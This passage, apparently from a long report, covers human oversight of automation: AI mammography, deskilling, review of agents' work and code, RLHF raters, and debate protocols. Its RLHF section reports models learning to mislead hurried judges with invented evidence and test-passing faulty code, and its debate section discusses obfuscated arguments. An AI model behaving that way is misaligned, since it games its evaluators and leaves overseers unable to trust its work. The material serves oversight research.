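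The trial had to be large because interval cancers are rare. The researchers calculated that they would need 100,000 women to have a good chance of ruling out a 20% increase in these cancers. If the cancers had been ten times rarer, they would have needed about a million. Even with a national programme to recruit from, the final result came almost five years after the first scan.

A company that uses a classifier to triage a coding agent's commands has no registry of missed harm, and the agent may change every few months. The company could still copy the random assignment and the practice of deciding in advance how many extra misses to accept.

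### Radiologists who get wrong advice

MASAI compared two ways of working on ordinary scans, so it doesn't show what happens to a radiologist when the software is wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in 2023 by giving 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists rated each scan on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. For 12 of 40 scans the suggested rating was wrong. Sánchez reports how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

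| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the software's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still less than half the time. A hospital that judged its radiologists only on scans the software rates correctly would not learn which of them could catch the software's mistakes.

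The correct suggestions presumably raised the first figure of about 80%, so only part of the fall from it is harm done by the wrong suggestions. Measuring that harm would require ratings of the same scans made with no suggestion. A wrong rating also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, because the scale has several categories and confusing two neighbouring ones may not change what happens to the patient.

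Experience protected readers better in a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at brain scans, some of which had false AI marks for an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as normal without the marks, but only 23% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal either way.

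Radiologists in MASAI were also willing to overrule the software. They were told to recall women with the extra-high-risk flag unless the program was obviously wrong, but they recalled only 39% of these women. One reason may be that they had to look at each scan before they could see the software's marks, much as forcing designs make people decide before they see a suggestion, whereas Dratsch's radiologists were given a suggested answer. But the MASAI protocol hides only the marks, and the radiologist sees the risk score from the start.

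### A cancer with a low score

A score that is too low is harder to catch than a false flag, which the radiologist can examine and reject. Suppose a woman has a small cancer but her scan scores 4. That one error removes the second reader, leaves the remaining reader without marks on the scan, and gives that reader good reason to expect no cancer, since radiologists find it in about 1 in 5,000 such scans.

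If the radiologist misses the cancer, the woman gets a normal result. Nobody looks at the scan again unless she notices a symptom or a later mammogram, 18 months to two years afterwards, shows the tumour. The normal result may also make her slower to see a doctor about a lump.

A rough estimate suggests that few women lose out in this way. Based on the pooled analysis, a second reader would find about 23 more cancers among 53,000 women. In earlier studies, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10, and scans with that score still get a second reader. If the same were true of the 23, the protocol would miss only two or three of them. The true number is probably higher, because cancers that are hard for one radiologist to see may also be hard for the software. It would still be small compared with the 76 extra cancers that radiologists found.

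The danger is greater if the software underrates a whole type of cancer. Invasive lobular cancer can look very faint on a mammogram, and it was the one major type that radiologists found less often with AI (31 cases compared with 40), though the difference may be due to chance. A software update or a new X-ray machine could create a similar weakness without anyone noticing. When the software fails completely, as it did for 342 women, the scan goes to ordinary double reading, but a wrong score doesn't trigger that safeguard.

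Checking the scores that the interval cancers' earlier scans had received would be a more efficient way to find such a weakness than random second readings of low-risk scans. A radiologist could spend weeks on random readings without finding a single missed cancer. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* checked earlier scans in a similar way for 46 interval cancers that followed screening with three-dimensional mammograms. Radiologists judged that 8 were clear misses and another 10 had shown small but significant signs. The AI system had marked the right place in 16 of the 46 and only a wrong place in 11.

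Such a review comes too late for the women concerned. Lång and colleagues plan to keep the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run updated software on them and compare the scores with the known outcomes. A hospital could run the same check before it installs an update. It could also mix old scans that show a visible cancer but got a low score from the software into the day's work, to measure how often a single reader catches what the software missed.

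### Losing the skill to work without help

A reader can catch the software's mistakes only if they can still read mammograms well without it. The best-known evidence that this skill can fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, software that highlights possible growths on the screen raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

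Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors in Poland performed without AI after they had become used to it. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors did without AI, some in the three months before their clinics introduced it and the rest in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The doctors may have come to depend on the highlights and searched less carefully without them. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed in the clinics, such as how busy they were. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts.

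A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp, or growth, of at least five millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
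| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

For experienced doctors in the Norwegian study, the odds of finding a polyp were between 24% lower and 12% higher after the AI period than before it. In Poland the odds fell by about 27%, slightly outside the Norwegian range. The studies are not directly comparable, however, because the Norwegian one left out the smallest polyps, which may be the first that a less careful doctor misses. It also had no comparison group, and its less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Together, the two studies do not settle whether a few months of using AI makes doctors worse without it.

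MASAI gives little sign of lost skill among radiologists. Ordinary double reading found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women during the trial, about the same as before it. But because of random assignment, the radiologists still read without AI in about half of their sessions, so they kept practising. A programme that switches to AI-supported reading altogether will lose that practice. It could keep some by sending a random tenth of its scans to ordinary double reading. The saving in readings would fall from 44% to about 40%, and the programme could keep comparing the two methods as the software changes.

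## Checking an agent's finished work

In batch review, an agent finishes a whole unit of work, such as a new feature or a price comparison, before a person checks it. The overseer doesn't have to approve each step, but must work out afterwards what the agent did. Agents therefore often supply a record of their actions with the result, and usually a written summary.

### Why records are hard to read

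*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit on a rental website. The agent returns an address. To check it, the person needs to know whether the agent searched in the right city, applied the student filter and sorted the results by price, none of which the address shows. A link to the website may open the page without the filter or the sorting. A written summary may list a filter that the agent never applied. The full log contains the evidence, but it is mixed in with failed clicks, abandoned searches and pages that wouldn't load.

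Zhang and colleagues went through the logs of 96 such tasks. The agents averaged about 12 steps per task, and a person would need only about 3 of them to verify the answer. Finding those steps took the researchers about 20 hours, or 12 to 13 minutes per task. Most people could probably search one rental website themselves in less time.

### Three studies with Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI is a Microsoft research system in which an agent uses a web browser, runs code and edits files for the user. Its record of the agent's work contains the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions and screenshots of the browser. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested this record and several alternatives. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar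 with agents.

In the first study, people had the agent do three tasks at once: order a pizza, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe website, and calculate what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again. Even so, the pizza order was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts, the recipe list in 5 of 10 and the aquarium calculation in 10 of 12.

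The aquarium errors were easy to overlook. In six attempts the agent could not find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. With the recipes, the agent usually failed to scroll to the section that listed appetizers. This kind of error is hard to spot in a record of the agent's actions, because the record doesn't show steps the agent skipped.

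People also disagreed about what counted as a mistake. One participant saw that the agent had found five of the six recipes and thought that was probably good enough. Aquarium prices varied by day, and of the three people who had spotted the estimated price, one wanted to use the average price, another the highest price and the third the weekend price.

Participants found the record long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter versions. The flowchart version showed the main actions. The citation version explained the answer in a short text with phrases linked to screenshots. The specification version turned the request into a checklist of requirements and listed the agent's assumptions, for example that the family would not bring guests. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, then judged whether finished answers were correct, and they could still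 open the full record.

| | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

People who used a flowchart to review what an agent did missed the most errors. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". An agent can follow a reasonable plan and still misread a price, and a flowchart of the plan won't show that mistake.

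The specification version had the best results but took the longest, and people went back to the full record more often when they used it. The comparison is rough because each version had its own three tasks, and the specification version's may have been easier.

For the last study, the researchers combined the full record with the specification. Clicking on a requirement took the reader to the relevant action and highlighted the evidence in the screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent could not confirm it, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with the original record and four with the new interface, and had about five minutes per answer. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the averages in the paper.

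| | Original record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average confidence when people accepted a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The paper expresses these differences as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual results vary), with a small correction for small samples. People caught errors 41 seconds faster on average with the new interface, and individual times typically varied by about a minute, so *g* is −0.65. If the times follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen successful check with the new interface would be faster than one without it about 68% of the time. By convention,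 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The effect on accuracy was small (*g* = 0.18). People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface and 35 of 48 with the original record. Both of the extra correct judgements concerned answers that were right, so the new interface did not increase the number of errors people caught.

The most worrying result is that people who missed an error were much more confident with the new interface than with the original record (*g* = 0.85). With the original record, people felt far surer when they accepted a right answer than when they accepted a wrong one, so doubt was a useful reason to look again. With the new interface, they felt about equally sure in both cases.

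Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to this false confidence. The ticks looked like a second check but repeated the agent's claims. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's record, so if the agent had wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a tick.

All of these effects are uncertain because there were so few participants. The interval for speed runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the new interface may not be faster. The interval for confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88. Both comparisons also treat judgements by the same person as if they came from different people, which can make the intervals too narrow. The true share of errors that people catch with either interface could plausibly be from about 35% to 72%.

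The setting may also have hidden a benefit. Participants could use the web, and many did the task themselves, which would reduce the difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't go to so much trouble in everyday life. People who check less at work than in the study would depend more on the ticks.

### Code that passes its tests

Unlike the aquarium visitors, programmers can check an agent's work by running the code. Automatic tests feed examples to a program and compare its output with the right answers. A failed test means something is wrong, but code that passes every test may still be wrong in a case that nobody tested.

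In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people look for this kind of error. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code that visibly failed the required tests in another two, and code with a silent defect that passed the tests in the last two. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Their code had to pass the tests before they could move on, but they were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

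One task was to calculate what a member of an organisation owed, given a list of approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal this, and neither did a test with a cancelled charge. But if a participant entered a charge followed by a refund of the same amount, the program showed a balance instead of zero.

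Participants did more than run the required tests in 65 of the 71 silent-defect cases with usable results, but they found and fixed the defect in only 28 of the 71 (39%).

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in general ways | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
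| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after testing the relevant risk | 26 |
| Fixed it in another way | 2 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, participants never tested anything specific to the task. They reran the example or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. When participants did produce evidence that could reveal the defect, they fixed it about three times out of four. Most of them needed help deciding what to test, which a rule requiring more checking would not have provided.

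Participants who missed a defect seldom suspected it. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Participants tended to rate themselves higher on tasks where they had spent more time than usual, and their average rating was higher when they found the defect.

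Time spent on a task was a better clue to whether people had resolved the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes when they had and 5.8 when they hadn't. Part of the difference is the time it takes to repair code, so making people wait five more minutes wouldn't necessarily help. Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish successful attempts from unsuccessful ones, which is another reason to doubt that employers can measure scrutiny with sensors.

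After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. In the second half they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28% in the first. They were more likely to recognise a defect, though no more likely to do extra checks. Their confidence hardly changed. The improvement may come from the feedback, from practice, or from a suspicion, which one participant mentioned, that the tasks contained traps.

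A visible failure may also make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with failing tests, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the result needs testing in a larger study.

Programming skill mattered more than familiarity with agents. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though the advanced group had only seven members. People who often used agents did no better than people who seldom did. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants had little at stake, which may have made them careless. But a third of the tasks contained a silent defect and another third failed openly, so participants had more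 reason for suspicion than most programmers have.

### Shortcuts that developers take

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, mostly several times a week. The developers prepared instructions and often planned the work with the agent, but rarely watched it run. They therefore relied heavily on reviewing the finished code, which they found hard because they hadn't written it. Corrections added to the work because an agent asked to fix one problem might also change something elsewhere, and the developer felt obliged to read everything again.

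To save time, many developers read the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it. People made a similar mistake with the flowchart, because a good plan doesn't guarantee good execution. Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the designer wanted, nobody would need to read the code. That may be true, but somebody has to think of testing for the risk that matters, and in most of the cases with silent defects, participants never did.

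Other developers skimmed function names, the agent's explanations or a diagram of how data moved through the program. Skimming can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function, but code that fails to subtract a refund looks ordinary. Developers using an unfamiliar programming language or library tended to trust the agent because they couldn't judge its choices. One gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although both agents may misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

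Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that these shortcuts are necessary adaptations, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. Their interviews suggest that some developers choose sensibly when to use them. One let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. Another read and approved every line of code that other people's systems depended on, because colleagues would ask him how it worked. Shortcuts are more dangerous when developers take them because they lack time or knowledge, since the code may still be important.

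Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when the developers mostly gave their agents small tasks. Longer tasks would produce more code to review and would probably make the shortcuts more tempting. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes an earlier study in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task progressed and overlooked details of the assistant's output.

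### Twice as much code to review

A company's records give some idea of how often reviewers skip a proper check, which interviews can't show. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that colleagues can review before somebody merges it (adds it to the main version of the program).

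| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target after ten months. Because it also had more active developers, the number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved about twice as many as before without a comment. On these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

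A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, particularly if it is small and correct. But the median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so it seems unlikely that the share needing no comment rose that much. Still, reviewers gave AI-written code some scrutiny. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

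He and colleagues found little change in two common measures of quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged went from 91% to 85%, which they describe as essentially flat, and the share that reverted, or undid, earlier changes fell slightly. If the company had started merging a lot of obviously broken code, developers should have had to undo more of it, so these figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

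Merge and revert rates are weak evidence that the reviewers were still catching the problems they used to catch. The merge rate depends on the reviewers' own decisions, so it can stay high because the code is good or because reviewers have become lenient. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, and they often repair the code instead. He and colleagues looked for such repairs and found that authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But they looked only 7 and 14 days ahead. The breast screening trial waited two years for missed cancers to appear, and a security hole or a badly organised program can take as long to cause trouble.

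This was one company with generous budgets and an unusual enthusiasm for AI, but other data show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter and found that human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines over time, whether or not the code showed signs of AI use. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of the merged pull requests written by people with AI help in open-source projects received no review or comment from anyone but the author.

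### Shorter checks that still find errors

Overseers need something shorter than the full record, but a summary can leave out the step that went wrong and make them more confident that the work is correct. Zhang and colleagues built a system, HANSEL, that selects evidence instead of summarising it. It uses a language model to pick out the web pages that an agent relied on, and reopens them with the same filters and search terms. Someone checking an agent's search for a Detroit apartment could see that it had searched in the wrong place, correct the location on the page and get new results.

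HANSEL found 86% of the pages that the researchers had marked as necessary, and a reviewer would have no obvious sign that the rest were missing. In a test with 14 people, it reduced the time and effort needed, but that comparison covers only the tasks that people completed correctly. So it doesn't show whether they caught more errors, or whether the selected pages made them overconfident when they missed an error.

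Checking one source against another seems to help more than looking at the result alone. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people reviewed an agent's work in office software, such as rows in a spreadsheet, using either a chat record or a diagram of the workflow. Those who looked only at the output judged it correctly in 1 of 10 cases, and those who also looked at the workflow were right in 4 of 8. When people compared sources, for example by rerunning a step and checking its result against the final output, they were right in 17 of 23. They chose how to check, so the more capable reviewers may have chosen the better method. Rerunning a step may still help in itself, because it produces new evidence, which a summary of the agent's account does not.

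Before showing the agent's summary, a review tool could ask the overseer to name one way the result might be wrong. For the billing program, the overseer might question how it handles refunds. This would be a forcing design like those that reduced overreliance in the meal-choice experiment, and it addresses the stage at which most of the failures in *Looks Fine to Me* occurred. None of these studies tested this kind of prompt. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools could also show which requirements the passing tests leave out. The agent that wrote the code should not produce this list, because if it forgot about refunds, it may leave them off the list too.

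All of these checks take time, and the company that He and colleagues studied was already short of reviewers. The researchers recommend that companies plan review capacity along with output, set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. A company might let prototypes through on automated tests alone and require someone to write a new test for any change to its billing code.

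To find out whether the reviews work, the company could plant silent defects in some pull requests and count how many its reviewers catch. The defects would have to pass the existing tests, since a test failure would show only whether reviewers had run the tests. The company would also have to block every planted change from being merged, even if reviewers approve it.

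## Human judges with little time in AI training

When people rate a chatbot's answers to help train it, a mistake that many of them make in the same way can change how the chatbot answers everyone, whereas a mistake that a code reviewer misses stays in one program.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A company collects answers from a language model and pays human raters to say whether each answer is good or which of two is better. Human ratings are too expensive to collect for every answer the model writes during training, so the company trains a second program, the reward model, to predict them. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

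The reward model learns the raters' mistakes along with their good judgements. Suppose a model gets half of its hard questions right. When it writes plainly, raters approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, or 60% overall. When it writes confidently and adds impressive statistics, they approve 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, or 80% overall. Training will favour the confident style, even though the model is right no more often and raters miss 70% of its errors instead of 40%. Raters' random mistakes do less damage because they affect both styles about equally and tend to average out over many ratings.

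### Raters on a timer

*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces a September 2025 Guardian article about people who rate answers from Google's AI models. Ten of the raters complained of ever tighter deadlines. One, who worked on Gemini for the contractor GlobalLogic, at first had 30 minutes for each task. About six months later, she had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate a response of around 500 words.

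Reading 500 words takes about two minutes. If a response of that length makes 20 factual claims, a judge had about 84 seconds to check each one under the old time limit and has about 39 under the new one. Thirty-nine seconds may be enough to look up a date, but not to find out whether a medical study supports a claim.

Some raters have had even less time. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cites a Bloomberg report that people who rated Bard, Gemini's predecessor, sometimes had as little as three minutes. In a survey of data workers published by the Communications Workers of America, a union, more than half of those given an estimated time per task felt that it was often too short for accurate work. 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. These are workers' own accounts, and a union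 has an interest in publishing them, but no company has released figures on how often its hurried raters are wrong.

### Models that learned to look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on what can happen to a model trained on such judgements. People judged answers from small language models before and after RLHF. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, though the average passage would take roughly 15 minutes to read in full. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program.

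After training, people approved more of the answers, but the share that were correct barely changed. The table's last two columns give the miss rate on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
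| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters worked at least as hard after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on passages both before and after, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote.

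Wen and colleagues had no large set of human ratings for programming, so they imitated human raters. Because people in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to pass the checks a hurried person makes. When they instead rewarded the model for programs that were actually correct, it became more accurate and misled people far less often.

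The experiment had no group of raters with unlimited time, so it can't show whether the time limits were to blame. The reward in the first row of the table came from people who had rated answers without any time limit, and the model still learned to mislead. Giving raters more time might therefore reduce the problem without removing it. The models were tiny by current standards, and nobody has repeated the full experiment with human raters and a leading model.

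*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents that do safety research. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the ones that remain tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to notice. A reviewer who sees fewer errors might conclude that the work has improved when it has only become harder to check.

Replacing tired people with AI judges doesn't remove the tendency to accept wrong answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested AI judges in 20 combinations of models, tasks and formats. In 14 of these combinations, at least 70% of the judges' errors were cases where they accepted a wrong answer.

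### Smaller questions and second opinions

"Scalable oversight" refers to methods that let people supervise work they could not judge unaided. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the idea as reducing hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably.

One way to help judges with little time is to break a question into parts. To check whether a summary of a 40-page contract is accurate, a company could ask about one page at a time. At three minutes a page, the whole check still takes two hours, but several people can share it, or an AI model can answer most of the parts while people check a sample. Combining the answers is difficult because page 4 may grant a right that page 31 takes away, and two raters who each saw only one of those pages would both approve a misleading summary.

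Raters who each judge one piece of evidence can also miss that the pieces overlap. If ten studies rely on the same faulty data, ten raters may each approve one study, and the result looks like ten independent confirmations. The forum version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that existing methods, including debate, have no good way to combine such correlated evidence.

Another way is to have an AI model write a critique that points out possible flaws, so that the judge knows where to look. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, found that critiques helped people catch bugs in code, but warned that bugs the model had made up could lead people to make mistakes.

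A judge can also reject a wrong answer for the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most studies of scalable oversight check whether judges reach the right verdict, but seldom whether they found the real flaw. Their collection of expert-checked errors includes arguments that correctly call a program faulty but blame the wrong part. A company that rewarded its critic model for such arguments would teach it to invent objections. Rejecting the faulty program was still right, but the same invented objection might later lead a judge to reject correct code, which matters more.

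### A debate over 1,024 expense claims

A critique is one-sided because nobody responds to it. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner, which training rewards. The judge only has to settle the dispute, which the debaters can narrow to a small point.

Suppose an AI model, Alice, has gone through 1,024 expense claims, decided which were for business, and reported that a company owes its staff €500,100. A second model, Bob, says the total is wrong. Alice has wrongly accepted claim 389, a €100 birthday cake for an employee's son. The judge doesn't know this and has no time to read all the claims.

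Alice first has to state the running total after claim 512, the halfway point. Bob compares it with his own. If her figure is wrong, there is a mistake in the first half, and if it is right, the mistake must be in the second. Bob picks the half with the mistake, Alice states the total in the middle of that half, and so on.

| Round | Alice gives the total after claim | Her figure is | The dispute narrows to claims |
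|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Wrong | 1 to 512 |
| 2 | 256 | Right | 257 to 512 |
| 3 | 384 | Right | 385 to 512 |
| 4 | 448 | Wrong | 385 to 448 |
| 5 | 416 | Wrong | 385 to 416 |
| 6 | 400 | Wrong | 385 to 400 |
| 7 | 392 | Wrong | 385 to 392 |
| 8 | 388 | Right | 389 to 392 |
| 9 | 390 | Wrong | 389 to 390 |
| 10 | 389 | Wrong | 389 |

The debaters now agree on the total after claim 388 but not after claim 389, so the judge looks at one receipt and decides whether a birthday cake was a business expense. Checking every claim at 90 seconds each would take the judge nearly 26 hours, whereas the debate takes 90 seconds of the judge's time. With a million claims, the debate would need 20 rounds but still only one human judgement.

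Lying about a halfway total won't keep Alice from being caught. The starting point is right and the final total is wrong, so whatever halfway total she gives, at least one half contains a false step, and Bob can choose that half. If Alice is honest and Bob is not, all her totals are right, and any step he picks will be correct.

Disputes about code can narrow in a similar way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an argument over a large code change that comes down to which version of a library the company's live system uses. The judge can look that up without reading the change.

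### How much human judgement the theory requires

The original debate proposal assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved that an honest debater can win without much more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even if a dishonest opponent has unlimited computing power.

For a calculation of *T* steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to *T* × log *T*. The number of human judgements is *O*(1), so it stays below some fixed number however long the calculation gets. Debate saves the judge from having to read the full argument, but the proof covers only arguments that a person could check in full given enough time.

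People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a version of their result in which each human answer is partly random. In their example, Alice reviews research on caffeine and learning and excludes a study because of a clear flaw in its methods. She predicts that 75% of raters would agree. If Bob objects, actual raters judge the question, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

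This version requires that small shifts in opinion have only a limited effect on the final answer. If every judgement's probability of a "yes" changes by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer must change by at most *K* times that amount. The number of ratings for the disputed step grows with *K*² but not with the length of the argument.

The number of ratings can be very large even though it is fixed. The protocol as written requires 192 × *d*² × log 100 ratings, where *d* is 150*K*. Even with *K* = 1, that is about 20 million, because the judge has to estimate the raters' opinion to within a fraction of a percentage point. The formula is designed to make a proof work, and a practical version could use far fewer ratings if it accepted a weaker guarantee. But the theorem doesn't show that a handful of raters would be enough.

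A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), measures how much of the debate the judge has to read. In its model, Alice writes out every step of a calculation made of *m* simple logical operations, and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads log₂ *m* bits to learn which step Bob means and three more for the step's result and its two inputs. For about a million steps, that is 23 bits in total. A person can't read an argument bit by bit, because even one sentence needs some context, so this figure is a poor guide to how many minutes a human judge would need. The judge in the model is also a machine that applies its rules perfectly.

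### When nobody can find the false step

Halving works only if Bob can tell which half contains the mistake. Suppose Alice claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to find out that the claim is false, but no known method can find the factors in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he can't tell which, and he loses if he picks a true one.

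Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it arose without prompting in early debate experiments. In prover-estimator debate, the subject of the 2025 paper, Bob instead estimates how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true. Alice must then pick a claim where his estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Her reward depends on how far off the estimate is.

If one of the ten claims is false and nobody, including Alice, can tell which, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will then usually pick a true claim, for which Bob's estimate is only 10 points too low. If she hides the mistake again in the next round, his estimate is off by about one point, so she gains very little by hiding it. The human judge is needed only in the last round, to settle a question small enough to answer directly.

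Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win if she knows the answers to her own claims and her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts create only small doubts about its conclusion. In their definition, if each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρ* × *ε* of changing. In their example, two-thirds of studies support a drug. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, so *ρ* is 4. By contrast, a chain of 1,000 steps that must all be right has a *ρ* of 1,000, so a doubt of 0.1% about each step could undermine the conclusion.

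The protocol rejects unstable arguments even if they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. It needs stability only to accept correct arguments. Without stability, an honest Bob can still defeat a false argument on average, with computing power comparable to Alice's. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

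The guaranteed reward for honesty is also small, at 1 ÷ *ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. With *ρ* = 4 and ten levels, Alice's guaranteed average reward is about one four-millionth of the maximum reward in the last round. A company that trained models this way would probably struggle to detect such a small difference among the errors of real judges.

### Judges who make predictable mistakes

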